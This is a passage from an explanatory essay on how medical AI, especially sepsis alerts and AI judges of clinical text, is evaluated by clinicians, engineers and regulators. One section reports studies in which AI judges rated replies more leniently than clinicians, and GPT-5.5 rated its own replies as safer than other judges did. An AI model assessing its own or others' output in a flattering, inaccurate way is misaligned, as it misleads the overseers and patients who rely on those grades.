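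The raw figures somewhat overstate how much the physicians agreed. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two graders marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. By a rough calculation, agreement of 77.5% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.37, not far above the figure for the sepsis vignettes.

Missing information mattered more than whether individual physicians were strict or lenient graders. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation was vague or left out relevant facts, compared with 13% of cases with no such uncertainty. They also disagreed in only 13% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, perhaps because they found it easy to agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual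 graders barely changed the disagreement rate.

Better-written test conversations might remove some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot show how much of the remaining variation comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

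### When AI does the grading

Clinicians cannot read everything that medical AI writes. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, one company's software alone drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. So developers increasingly use a second language model, called an AI judge, to grade the output of the first. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 7 healthcare studies that used AI judges in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026. Where researchers had compared the judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied greatly between tasks.

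*Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution* (Philipp, 2026) used 3,800 items in German to compare AI judges with ten practising physicians. As the title indicates, a judge could match clinicians' level of agreement and still lack their caution, so agreement alone may be the wrong test.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (July 2026), Afrasyab examined that lack of caution more closely. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message from 50 HealthBench conversations and gave the shortened versions to four models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A safe reply would ask for the missing details or avoid a firm answer. The same four models then graded all 200 replies, and two independent clinicians graded 50 of them without knowing which model wrote each one.

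The four AI judges credited between 66% and 84% of those 50 replies with appropriate uncertainty, while one clinician credited 52% and the other 70%. All four were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. Agreement between the two clinicians had a kappa of 0.47, so the size of the AI judges' error depends on which clinician we treat as correct.

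The choice of judge also changed how safe a model appeared. When GPT-5.5 graded its own replies, it rated 14% of them overconfident and ranked second of the four models. When the other three models graded them, the figure was 30% and GPT-5.5 ranked third. Part of the difference was due to GPT-5.5 being the most lenient judge overall. After Afrasyab adjusted for that, GPT-5.5 still had an advantage of about ten percentage points from grading itself, though the sample was too small to rule out chance for this one model.

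The deletions were also crude. The clinicians graded 50 replies from 33 shortened conversations, and 14 of those conversations still contained enough information for an answer. The gap between AI judges and humans was wider in the clinical cases where important information really was missing, but Afrasyab alone decided which cases those were.

Abou Mrad and colleagues (November 2026) report that the preferred text changed in 41.7% of comparisons when one AI judge replaced an expert panel. The figure comes from *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026), which used records from a German university hospital. Four clinicians compared 35 pairs of discharge summaries, each with one written by a person and one by a language model, on five criteria. The AI judge's verdict differed from the panel's in 73 of the 175 resulting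 comparisons. The panel preferred the human-written summary in 85% of its verdicts, while the judge did so in 66%.

The finding is weaker than the percentage alone suggests. With only 35 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 58%. The panel declared 14 ties and the judge none, so up to 14 of the 73 changes may have occurred only because the judge never declared a tie. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that hospitals can run on their own computers. Pakull and colleagues left out the leading commercial models, which may do better.

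Even so, ordinary disagreement among clinicians seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because human raters matched the panel's majority about 91% of the time. The judge also did worst on clinical utility, where it changed 54% of the verdicts. In another study, *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, nine physicians chose between AI-written notes. Pairs of physicians agreed on 62% to 74% of their choices, while an AI judge agreed with individual physicians on 46% to 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

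### Does disagreement weaken clinicians' claim to judge?

Setting the standard requires clinical judgment even if engineers or regulators do it. Either group could cite these findings to argue that it should replace doctors in that role, since specialists cannot agree on who has sepsis. But a computer can apply Sepsis-3 identically to every record only after somebody has decided what counts as a suspected infection. Developers also usually check AI judges against clinicians' ratings, so any disagreement in those ratings carries over into the check.

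Experts can also disagree about a label but agree about care. *Is "pre-sepsis" the new sepsis?* argues that doctors can treat the condition early and effectively without a precise definition. In the clearest of Rhee and colleagues' cases, nearly all the physicians agreed.

The evidence counts against treating one clinician's opinion as the right answer, however senior or confident the clinician. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three levels of heart risk. Their individual kappas against an agreed standard ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. Five of the eleven language models tested equalled or beat the clinicians' pooled figure of 0.52. A company could truthfully advertise such a model as performing at the level of doctors, even though the best doctor did far better. The pooled figure also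 doesn't show how far off the mistakes were. Some models put a patient two risk levels away from the correct one, which no clinician did.

The usual remedy is adjudication, in which several experts review each case and a fixed procedure settles their differences. Companies seeking FDA clearance also use it. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that reviewers first rate cases without seeing the AI's output or one another's ratings, and that researchers choose the method for resolving disagreements in advance. *High vasopressor doses are associated with decreased tissue oxygenation* describes a version for sepsis. Two anaesthetists labelled each patient independently, a more senior colleague resolved their disagreements, and a third label, "unsure", was available for cases nobody could settle.

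A panel's majority can be more reliable than a single expert. If each expert is right 80% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority in a panel of three will be right about 90% of the time, and in a panel of seven about 97%. This assumes that a right answer exists and that most experts tend towards it. If the experts all trained in the same hospital and share a mistaken habit, adding more of them will only make the mistake look more certain.

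Panels help much less when a profession is evenly split. In Rhee and colleagues' study, 49% of physicians diagnosed severe sepsis or septic shock in a patient with pneumonia, heart failure and shock. Two panels of three drawn from that group would reach opposite majority verdicts about half the time, and larger panels would hardly change this. A senior tie-breaker can settle the verdict, but does so by rank, without new evidence. Labelling such patients "unsure" is more honest, but researchers who then drop them test the model only on easier patients. Voting also can't settle whether a panel should apply Sepsis-3 or Medicare's definition, because that depends on what the hospital wants the alert to do.

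Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest treating disagreements about fact differently from disagreements of judgment. Whether a note kept the instruction to seek emergency care is a matter of fact, so a panel should correct whoever got it wrong. Competent clinicians may differ on whether a note is complete enough, so researchers should keep the original ratings and show where the AI falls among them. They should also report results separately for cases on which clinicians agreed and cases on which they split. A hospital choosing a sepsis model could then see whether the model's errors mostly involve patients doctors disagree about or patients any of them would have recognized as septic.

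## What do clinicians count as proof that a system is safe?

Clinicians tend to consider a tool safe if patients do better with it than without it and if the staff who receive its output can act on it. A sepsis model can fail this test even if its verdicts closely match an expert panel's, because it may not make any patient better off. Many clinicians add that only people with a duty of care can judge whether a tool is safe, since they examine the patient, give the treatment and answer for the result.

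An accurate alert helps a patient only if it arrives before the staff have worked out the problem themselves and reaches someone with the authority to treat. That person also has to believe it and find time to respond, and the treatment has to work better when given earlier. The AUC measures none of these conditions. At Michigan, most of the Epic model's correct alerts would have added little, because clinicians treated those patients in time anyway.

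Researchers measure accuracy far more often than benefit. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), a review of alerts in emergency care, covers 11 studies, only three of which looked at patients' outcomes or treatment. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) searched for studies that compared the results of clinicians using an AI tool on current patients with the results of care without it. They found nine, four of them on sepsis.

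### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

The largest of those four sepsis studies examined the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University built and installed in five hospitals in and around Maryland. The model uses vital signs, laboratory results, notes and medical history. Its designers left out antibiotics, which makes its alerts less likely to reflect a suspicion that a doctor has already acted on. After an alert, a clinician can open a page to see the model's analysis and record whether the patient has sepsis.

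The team published three papers on TREWS in 2022, in *Nature Medicine* and a sister journal. One measured how clinicians responded to its alerts in 469,419 patient encounters over two years. TREWS flagged 82% of the patients with sepsis. Per 1,000 encounters, it raised alerts on about 67 patients, 17 of whom had sepsis. Clinicians recorded a judgment on 89% of the alerts, usually within three hours.

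That is an unusually high response. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It attributes TREWS's better results in large part to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it, but notes that the two systems also differed in their training data, prediction targets and hospital support.

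The main paper is about whether patients benefited. During the study TREWS monitored 590,736 patients, and the researchers analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert no one confirmed in that time. After statistical adjustment, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group, a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies death rates of roughly 14% and 18%. The first group also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

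### Why a quick response can mislead

This kind of comparison can make an ineffective alert appear to save lives. Suppose an alert that has no effect on anyone flags 1,000 septic patients. Of these, 600 have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and 400 have a confusing illness and a 25% risk. Doctors confirm 80% of the obvious cases within three hours but only 40% of the confusing ones. The group with prompt confirmation contains 480 obvious and 160 confusing cases, and about 14% of them die. In the other group, 20% die. The alert appears to have cut deaths by almost a third, but the death rates differ only because the second group has a larger share of confusing cases.

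Staffing can produce the same illusion. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that a patient whose alert waits for hours may have an overstretched team. That patient would be at greater risk with or without the software.

The TREWS researchers knew this, so they left out patients already on antibiotics, adjusted for how ill the others were when the alert fired, and described the result as an association. Their data on responses suggest that the remaining bias could run in either direction. Clinicians more often dismissed alerts on septic patients who were severely ill in other ways, which would make TREWS look better than it was. They also more often dismissed alerts on younger patients, who usually have a better chance of survival, and this would make it look worse. Taj and colleagues rated the study at serious risk of bias because prompt confirmation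 may depend on how clear the diagnosis is and how many staff are on duty.

Even with perfect adjustment, the study would not show a hospital deciding whether to buy TREWS how its patients would do without it. Every patient in the analysis was in a hospital that had the system, so the study compared a fast response with a slow or negative one. There is also a commercial interest. Scientific American reported that Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded Bayesian Health. The company sells a product based on TREWS that the FDA has since cleared.

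*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) used the same design. It followed 2,906 ward patients whom a model had flagged as high-risk. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours and 2.07% of the rest. The second group consists of patients whose alerts staff did not act on, although the study calls it "usual care".

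### What the randomized trials found

Randomization removes this problem because chance, rather than a clinician's reaction, determines who gets the alert. The largest randomized trial of sepsis alerts on hospital wards is SCREEN, which *JAMA* published online in December 2024. It covered 60,055 patients on 45 wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert ran silently on every ward at first, and researchers then switched it on in five more wards every two months, in random order.

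SCREEN tested an alert that used qSOFA rather than machine learning. qSOFA gives one point each for confusion, fast breathing and low blood pressure (*Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*). Once the alert was live, both the nurse and the doctor had to acknowledge it. Patients' risk of dying in hospital within 90 days fell by 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 23%. In the 12 hours after an alert, doctors ordered intravenous fluids about twice as often and also ordered more lactate tests.

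The trial also found harms. More patients needed kidney replacement therapy or caught *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics, and staff made more emergency calls for cardiac arrest. HealthManagement's *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* notes that the extra calls may not reflect extra arrests. Because the alert reached more wards over time, the estimate also depends on separating the alert's effect from other changes between 2019 and 2021, including the pandemic. Even so, the alert, which uses a rule that a nurse could work out by hand, now has stronger evidence of saving lives than any machine-learning sepsis alert.

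Machine-learning sepsis alerts have done well in smaller trials that measured treatment more than survival. Taj and colleagues describe two such trials in emergency departments, one in the United States and one in Thailand. The Thai trial compared its model with an older rule-based alert, and the typical patient received antibiotics only four minutes sooner with the model. Two later trials tested models that predict any serious deterioration, including sepsis.

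| Trial | What staff received | Result with the tool and without it |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 (598 patients) | A flag in the record and a message to a pharmacist | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours, against 3.0; 24.1 days alive and out of hospital in the first 28, against 22.5 |
| Thailand, 2024 (574 patients) | An alert on a shared screen | Antibiotics within an hour for 68%, against 60% |
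| SCREEN, 2024 (60,055 patients) | A rule-based alert that staff had to acknowledge | Risk of death 15% lower |
| CONCERN, 2025 (over 60,000 patients) | An hourly risk score | Risk of death over 35% lower |
| Virginia, 2026 (10,422 hospital visits) | A display of risk over time, with no required response | No improvement |

CONCERN predicts deterioration from how nurses keep records, for example when a nurse checks a patient more often than usual or at an odd hour. Critics faulted Epic's first model for relying on clinicians' behaviour, but CONCERN does so deliberately. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, nurses often notice a change in colour or alertness before the vital signs move, but a worry written in the notes may not prompt anyone to act. The score makes that worry visible to the whole team.

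CONCERN relies almost entirely on clinicians' suspicions, so an accuracy test that discounted them, as the later Michigan study did for Epic, would remove nearly all the information it uses. Yet patients did better with it. An alert that repeats a nurse's suspicion is useless to that nurse, but it may save a life by reaching a doctor who had not heard. The effect is large for a tool of this kind, and the team that developed CONCERN also led the trial, so the trial needs repeating elsewhere. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports that 37 hospital units used the tool and 37 did not, a fairly small number to randomize.

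*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) reports the Virginia trial, which took place on an 85-bed heart ward. Staff were trained on the display but not told how to respond to it. They moved 11% of patients into or out of beds that had the display, and tended to move sicker patients into those beds. The researchers had to drop the moved patients from the analysis, which weakens the negative result. They concluded that future designs should pay more attention to how clinicians interpret such displays and communicate about them.

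Better compliance with a quality measure does not guarantee better outcomes either. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers randomized 66 emergency doctors in San Diego to receive either the usual feedback on their sepsis care or prompt feedback from a language model. Compliance with SEP-1, Medicare's sepsis measure, was 83% with the AI feedback and 70% without it, according to Clinical Trials Arena. Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly, but with 301 patients the trial could have detected only a very large difference.

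### Who makes an alert usable?

Hospital staff may have to do a lot of work before a risk score leads to treatment. In 2018, Duke University Hospital's emergency department began using Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model. *Repairing Innovation* (2020), an ethnography by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, examines its introduction. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watched the scores on a tablet and phoned the emergency doctor about patients at high risk.

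These calls reversed the usual order, in which doctors make the diagnosis and nurses carry out the plan. The nurses learned to read a patient's record before phoning, to choose a moment when the doctor could talk, and to describe a risk without appearing to tell the doctor what to think. Elish and Watkins call this repair work, because the nurses were fixing a disruption the tool had caused. An evaluation of the model alone would not have measured this work, and a hospital that bought the model without assigning anyone to do it might get worse results.

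The developers could not easily explain why the model gave a particular score, but they did not treat this as the main obstacle to trust. In *"The Human Body Is a Black Box"* (2020), Mark Sendak, Elish and colleagues point out that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. The developers focused on defining the problem with clinicians, building relationships with staff, leaving the final decision to doctors and collecting feedback.

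*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports interviews with 20 clinicians at a community hospital about TREWS, a sepsis warning system. They had come to trust it through experience and the endorsement of experts, without needing a deep understanding of machine learning. But TREWS showed them information about each alert, so the interviews don't establish that explanations are unnecessary. Trust is also weak evidence of safety, since staff may grow used to a tool that does no good.

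### Clinicians disagree with one another

Doctors and nurses have different powers when they think an alert is wrong. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* described a cancer nurse in California whose hospital's software had flagged a leukaemia patient for sepsis. She was sure the alert had been triggered by blood counts typical of leukaemia, not by an infection. She could override it only with a doctor's approval, and she risked discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood as the hospital's rules required, although this carried a small risk of infection.

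The case shows that "clinicians can act on it" may mean, for a nurse, that she has to act on it, though one case cannot show how often nurses are right about such alerts. Nurses can have the opposite problem when a prediction model has not reached its threshold. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026) notes that nurses who are worried about a patient then find it harder to justify calling for help.

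Clinicians' views also differ by seniority. For *The AI of the beholder* (2024), Scarbrough, Chen and Patriotta interviewed 40 people in English radiology, many of them connected with breast cancer screening. The 16 front-line staff mostly saw AI as an intruder. They feared that it would alarm patients and weaken their own skills, and that they would be blamed if they overruled it and a cancer appeared later. One pointed out that staff must read 5,000 mammograms a year to stay proficient, and asked where they would find the other 2,500 if a machine took half.

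The eight managers, who were also clinicians, saw AI as a way to cope with staff shortages. The 16 leaders, who were academics and officers of professional bodies, saw it as a chance to expand the profession. Scarbrough and colleagues attribute these differences to whom each group mainly serves: patients, the hospital or the profession. A hospital that consulted only its clinical managers could therefore report that clinicians supported a tool that most of its users distrusted.

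Opinion is less divided when AI would act without a clinician. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants about AI that issues prescriptions without anyone reviewing each one. Utah is already piloting such a system for renewals of 192 drugs. At most about 5% of respondents supported this kind of AI for new prescriptions or for refills of high-risk drugs. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs to patients without complex conditions.

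Two-thirds (67.4%) of the surveyed clinicians said they would not permit AI to prescribe unless it stopped and referred a case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set level. 86% already used AI at work, so unfamiliarity does not explain the opposition. But most respondents came from one university hospital system, and people with strong objections may have been more likely to reply. The survey also measured what clinicians would accept, not what would harm patients. Some commented that they did not want to be liable for an AI's mistakes.

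When LaRocco and colleagues asked clinicians who should set the confidence level, 59.5% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body with several kinds of member, and only 5.3% chose AI companies. These clinicians wanted a veto over individual prescriptions, but most were willing to let an institution set the general rule. This complicates the claim that only those with a duty of care can judge.

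### Do clinicians overrate their own judgment?

Critics suspect that clinicians defend their jobs in the name of patients, and some of the evidence comes from clinicians themselves. A leader in the radiology study said that professional bodies "have a role as protecting our members", including their roles and jobs. The worry about mammogram quotas is harder to classify as concern for patients or for jobs, because clinicians who read fewer mammograms may miss cancers for lack of practice and may also lose income.

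Clinicians can also be wrong about the patient in front of them. The TREWS team counted 2,463 septic patients whose alert a clinician had judged within three hours and who later needed at least four days of antibiotics, or died or moved to another hospital while still on them. Clinicians had dismissed the alert for 712 of these patients (29%). Dismissals were more common in the evening and at night. In a 2024 trial that Taj and colleagues include in their review, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher than those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 is much weaker than current models, but on its own it scored 16 points higher than the doctors working without it. Access to it barely helped the doctors, perhaps because they preferred their own conclusions.

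Clinicians can reasonably object to both findings. A dismissed alert shows what a doctor thought at the time, and some of the 712 patients may have developed sepsis later. The written cases contained facts that a clinician had already learned from a patient and thought worth recording. Clinicians also catch cases that models miss, including most of the septic patients Epic's model failed to flag at Michigan. CONCERN worked only because nurses' unease was informative.

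This reply supports keeping clinicians involved, but it does not make their experience sufficient proof. A nurse can tell within weeks whether most alerts come to nothing or arrive too late to matter, which an engineer with the test data may never find out. Effects on survival are harder to see. If the TREWS estimate is right, a prompt response prevents about one death for every 30 septic patients the system flags, and no doctor could reliably distinguish that from chance by watching a ward. The staff in Virginia valued their risk display enough to move sicker patients towards it, but the trial found no benefit from it.

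## What do engineers count as proof, and can they judge independently?

Engineers work with the records of thousands of patients, so they can measure effects on survival that are too small for a clinician to notice on the ward. The engineers behind medical AI come from two traditions with different ideas of proof. Machine-learning developers try to show that a model is right often enough on cases it wasn't trained on. Safety engineers, whose methods come from aviation, railways and chemical plants, list the ways a system could injure someone, reduce each risk and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

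### Scores on a test set

A developer usually trains a model on part of the available data and holds back the rest as a test set. When many developers use the same test set, it becomes a benchmark on which they can rank their models. The method requires few resources, and anyone with the data can repeat it. The Michigan study of Epic's first model was essentially a test of this kind on new patients, and it found weaknesses that did not appear in Epic's own figures.

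A model with a high average score can still fail dangerously. Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, gave 11 language models 690 medical scenarios, some altered to mislead, and scored each reply from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored 0 on at least one scenario. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, averaged 0.887 but never scored below 0.53. A hospital that cared most about the worst case might prefer the older model.

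One reply is weak evidence for that conclusion, since a single grading mistake could produce a zero. GPT-5, which was also one of the 11 models, did the first round of grading, and people checked about a tenth of the replies. The researchers all worked for John Snow Labs, which sells AI software for healthcare.

Test sets also leave out the software around the model. English doctors use a calculator called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's risk of heart attack and stroke. Software once mistranslated the codes in patients' records and gave some patients the wrong score, an error that testing the formula alone would not have revealed. Clinicians had to review seven years' worth of affected patients, according to *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025).

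### One hazard, step by step

Safety engineers look for this kind of failure before it happens. They usually follow the sequence in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The team states what the product is for and who will use it, then identifies hazards, or potential sources of harm. For each hazard, it estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, and compares the result with limits set in advance. Where the risk is too high, the team adds controls, checks that they work and assesses the remaining risk. It must also keep collecting reports of problems once the product is in use.

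Clinicians and engineers identify many of the hazards in workshops, where they go through each function of the product and ask "what if?" For a sepsis alert, they might ask what happens if a blood result arrives late.

Suppose a nurse takes blood at one in the morning from a patient who is becoming septic. The result shows that his kidneys are failing. It would normally reach his record within an hour, but the link between the laboratory's computer and the record has stalled, so it arrives at five. Until then the model uses yesterday's normal value, so the risk score stays low and no alert appears. The staff are reassured by the lack of an alert, and the patient gets antibiotics three hours late.

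The worst outcome is death, so the hazard gets the highest severity rating. To estimate its probability, the team multiplies the chances of each step. The invented figures below are for a hospital that treats 20,000 patients a year, 1,000 of them with sepsis.

| Step | Share of the previous row | Patients a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has sepsis | | 1,000 |
| Blood result arrives more than two hours late | 2% | 20 |
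| The result would have triggered an alert | 25% | 5 |
| Staff do not recognize the sepsis in time by themselves | 20% | 1 |
| Patient dies because of the delay | 10% | 0.1 |

The risk is therefore about one death in ten years. This assumes that staff are as observant when results are late as at other times, which may be too hopeful because results probably run late on the busiest nights. If staff missed half of the affected patients on those nights instead of a fifth, the estimate would rise to one death in four years.

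A test set would probably not reveal this hazard. Five missed alerts among 1,000 septic patients would lower the model's sensitivity by half a percentage point, for example from 80% to 79.5%. A test on stored records might not show even that drop if the file lists each result under the time the nurse drew the blood, because the model would then receive a value in the test that it did not have on the night.

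A machine-learning developer could fairly reply that a model with 80% sensitivity misses 200 septic patients a year even when every result is on time. Raising its sensitivity by one percentage point would help ten patients, twice as many as eliminating late results would. The two approaches are compatible because the model's failure to recognize sepsis is also a hazard, and a test set is the best way to estimate how often it happens.

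ISO 14971 ranks controls by how little they depend on people. The best is a design change, such as stopping the model from treating yesterday's result as current. The next is a protective measure, such as an on-screen notice that the score is missing a blood result. The weakest is a warning in the training material that patients without an alert may still have sepsis, because a tired nurse has to remember it. Controls can also create hazards. If 2% of the 20,000 patients have a late result, the notice will appear about 400 times a year to protect five people, and staff may learn to ignore it.

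Another standard, IEC 62304, covers how companies write, test and maintain medical software. It requires the most thorough checks where a failure could contribute to death or serious injury. The team would write down a requirement, such as showing the notice when a result is two hours overdue, and link it to the hazard and to a test. In the test, they would hold back a simulated patient's result and see whether the notice appeared. Passing shows that the software meets its specification, but not that two hours is the right limit or that nurses read the notice.

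The team then brings the evidence together in a safety case. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for release. The sepsis alert's safety case might claim, for example, that late blood results do not create an unacceptable risk. The hazard analysis, the test results and an audit of how often the laboratory is late would support that claim. A reader who disagrees can point to the weak step, which is harder to do with a single AUC.

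Suppose the controls protect four of the five affected patients, so that expected deaths fall to one in fifty years. The team cannot determine from either standard whether that risk is acceptable. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer sets the limits of acceptable risk, within the law. Those limits depend partly on how many lives the alert saves and partly on how much risk people are willing to accept, and engineers have no special authority on the second question.

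### A clinician's signature

In England, a clinician must sign off the engineers' work on health software. Two national standards require this, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the hospitals and other organisations that use the software. Both require a safety case and a hazard log, which records each hazard with its controls and remaining risk. A clinical safety officer, who must be a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in risk management, approves these documents.

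A manufacturer can use one safety case for all its customers, but each hospital has to write its own. For example, the manufacturer knows what the model does when a blood result is missing, but only the hospital knows how often its laboratory sends results late.

Registration matters because a clinician who approves a dangerous product could lose the right to practise. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), by Safehand, a consultancy whose work depends on the standards, says this risk creates "a very personal sense of jeopardy". But the standards are worded more loosely than intended. They ask for registration with a "professional body", which could include the British Medical Association, and the association cannot stop a doctor practising.

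The current versions date from 2018 and are under review. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that all 11 focus groups held in 2025 wanted the requirements to stay mandatory and found gaps, including in the governance of AI. In a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, NHS England asked whether experienced staff without professional registration should be able to become safety officers, a role now limited to registered clinicians.

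Although the standards are called "mandatory", health and care bodies must for now only "have regard to" them. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with such standards, which can extend to software suppliers, and NHS England expects the revised standards to rely on these powers.

Many hospitals have not done the paperwork. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, and 147 gave usable answers about compliance. Of the digital tools they reported, 17% had both safety cases and 70% had neither. No central body monitors compliance. The figures cover all kinds of health software, not only AI, and a tool without a safety case may still be safe. Some trusts reported three tools and others several hundred, so they probably counted in different ways, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

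A completed safety case may not prove much. Flashman (2026), in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, supports the standards but argues that organisations often treat them as documents to produce for a purchase. Flashman, who works for the charity Patient Safety Learning, wants safety officers to have more time, authority and protection. Without the power to delay a bad product, an officer could still lose a licence for approving it.

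### Are AI engineers a profession?

An engineer who builds a sepsis alert usually needs no licence, which in the United States affects malpractice suits. A patient can sue a doctor for falling below the standards of the medical profession. Software customers have tried to bring similar claims against programmers since the 1980s, mostly without success.

Tobey (2018), in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, reviewed the cases and found that judges usually noted that software lacked the marks of a profession, such as uniform training, standards set by the field itself and state licensing. In *Superior Edge v. Monsanto* (2014), Monsanto complained that a software company had failed to deliver a working product on time, and asked the court to hold the company to the standard of a skilled profession. The court refused, partly because Missouri generally limited such claims to licensed fields.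 Customers could still sue on other grounds, such as breach of contract.

A few courts disagreed. In 1986 an Indiana court held that commissioning software was more like consulting a lawyer than buying seed corn or soap. Three years later, in *Diversified Graphics v. Groves*, a federal appeals court held computer consultants to a professional standard. The judge in *Superior Edge* declined to follow that decision because the consultants worked for an accounting firm, and accountancy was already a profession. Tobey thinks the judge misread the decision, since the appeals court had based it on the consultants' knowledge of computers.

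Tobey expected AI to make the majority view harder to defend, because when software takes over a doctor's decision, the programmer may be the nearest person left to hold responsible. He also pointed to signs that the field was maturing, including a licensing exam for software engineers that Texas announced in 2012. But no law required most programmers to take the exam, and the national council that ran it dropped it in 2019 because so few people had taken it.

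### A licence to build AI

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) that anyone who builds commercial AI products in the United States should need a licence. Sharma argues that harmful AI often results from bad engineering decisions, and that engineers are better placed than regulators or courts to prevent them.

Under Sharma's proposal, Congress would create a federal licensing board of engineers and members of the public. The board would first decide what counts as AI engineering. Training a model would count, but Sharma leaves open whether testing one would. Academic research and open-source work could remain outside the scheme. Applicants would have to complete approved training, including in safety and ethics, and show competence. The board and professional associations would then write detailed technical standards. Colleagues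 or members of the public could report an engineer who broke them, and penalties would range from a fine to loss of the licence.

Licensing would also remove courts' main reason for rejecting malpractice claims. This would help injured people and protect careful engineers, because a court would ask whether the engineers had followed accepted practice, not just whether the product had failed. Sharma hopes licensing would also help engineers resist pressure from their employers. A hospital cannot make its doctors cut costs in a way that amounts to malpractice, and a licensed engineer could similarly refuse to skip a safety check.

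Engineers might use the board to keep out competitors, and Sharma concedes that this happens in other occupations. American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, and doctors' control of medical boards has helped them limit entry to the profession. Boards can also be too lenient, and state medical boards often lack the staff to investigate complaints. Sharma would therefore give the federal board a proper budget, make discipline more transparent and fill half the seats with people who do not practise AI engineering. A separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards.

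Sharma adds that competition law already restrains licensing boards, and cites a 2015 Supreme Court decision against North Carolina's dental board. That was a state board run by practising dentists, so the decision may offer little protection against a federal board. The other safeguards are stronger, but they make the scheme less like self-government. If practising engineers hold half the seats and a government agency enforces the board's rules, the scheme is quite close to the regulation that Sharma considers too slow and inexpert.

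Another legal scholar, Bryan Choi, doubts that courts should apply a professional standard to AI engineers yet, because the field is young and has not agreed on its standards. Sharma replies that licensing would push it to agree. Sharma had pointed out earlier, in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), that professional standards often begin as crude rules against the worst practices. That is a reasonable answer for gross errors, such as testing a model on its own training data, but it is less convincing for sepsis alerts, where researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether to score a model by the patient or by the hour.

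It is also unclear which rule a licensed engineer would have broken by building Epic's first model. Using billing codes to identify sepsis was common practice, and Epic reported an AUC to its customers. Requiring an outside test before sale would have helped, but a regulator could impose that requirement on the company without licensing engineers.

Another objection is that executives, not engineers, decide what a company builds and when. Sharma's comparison with doctors partly answers this, but doctors can refuse because hospitals cannot lawfully replace them with unlicensed staff. AI engineers would gain similar power only if the law covered most of the work and the company could not move it abroad. The closest existing test, England's safety officers, is discouraging. These officers already have licences to lose, yet most of the tools in the NHS survey had no safety case. Sharma's scheme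 would at least add a body to investigate complaints, which the English standards lack.

### Who checks the seller's engineers?

The people who best understand a commercial AI system usually work for the company that sells it. They know how the model treats missing values, what data it learned from and which faults customers have reported. They also depend on the company for their pay, and Sharma notes that only a handful of companies can afford to develop the most advanced AI. Under ISO 14971 the manufacturer decides how much risk is acceptable, and under DCB0129 it appoints the clinician who signs the safety case. An honest developer can still choose, from several defensible tests, the one on which the product does best.

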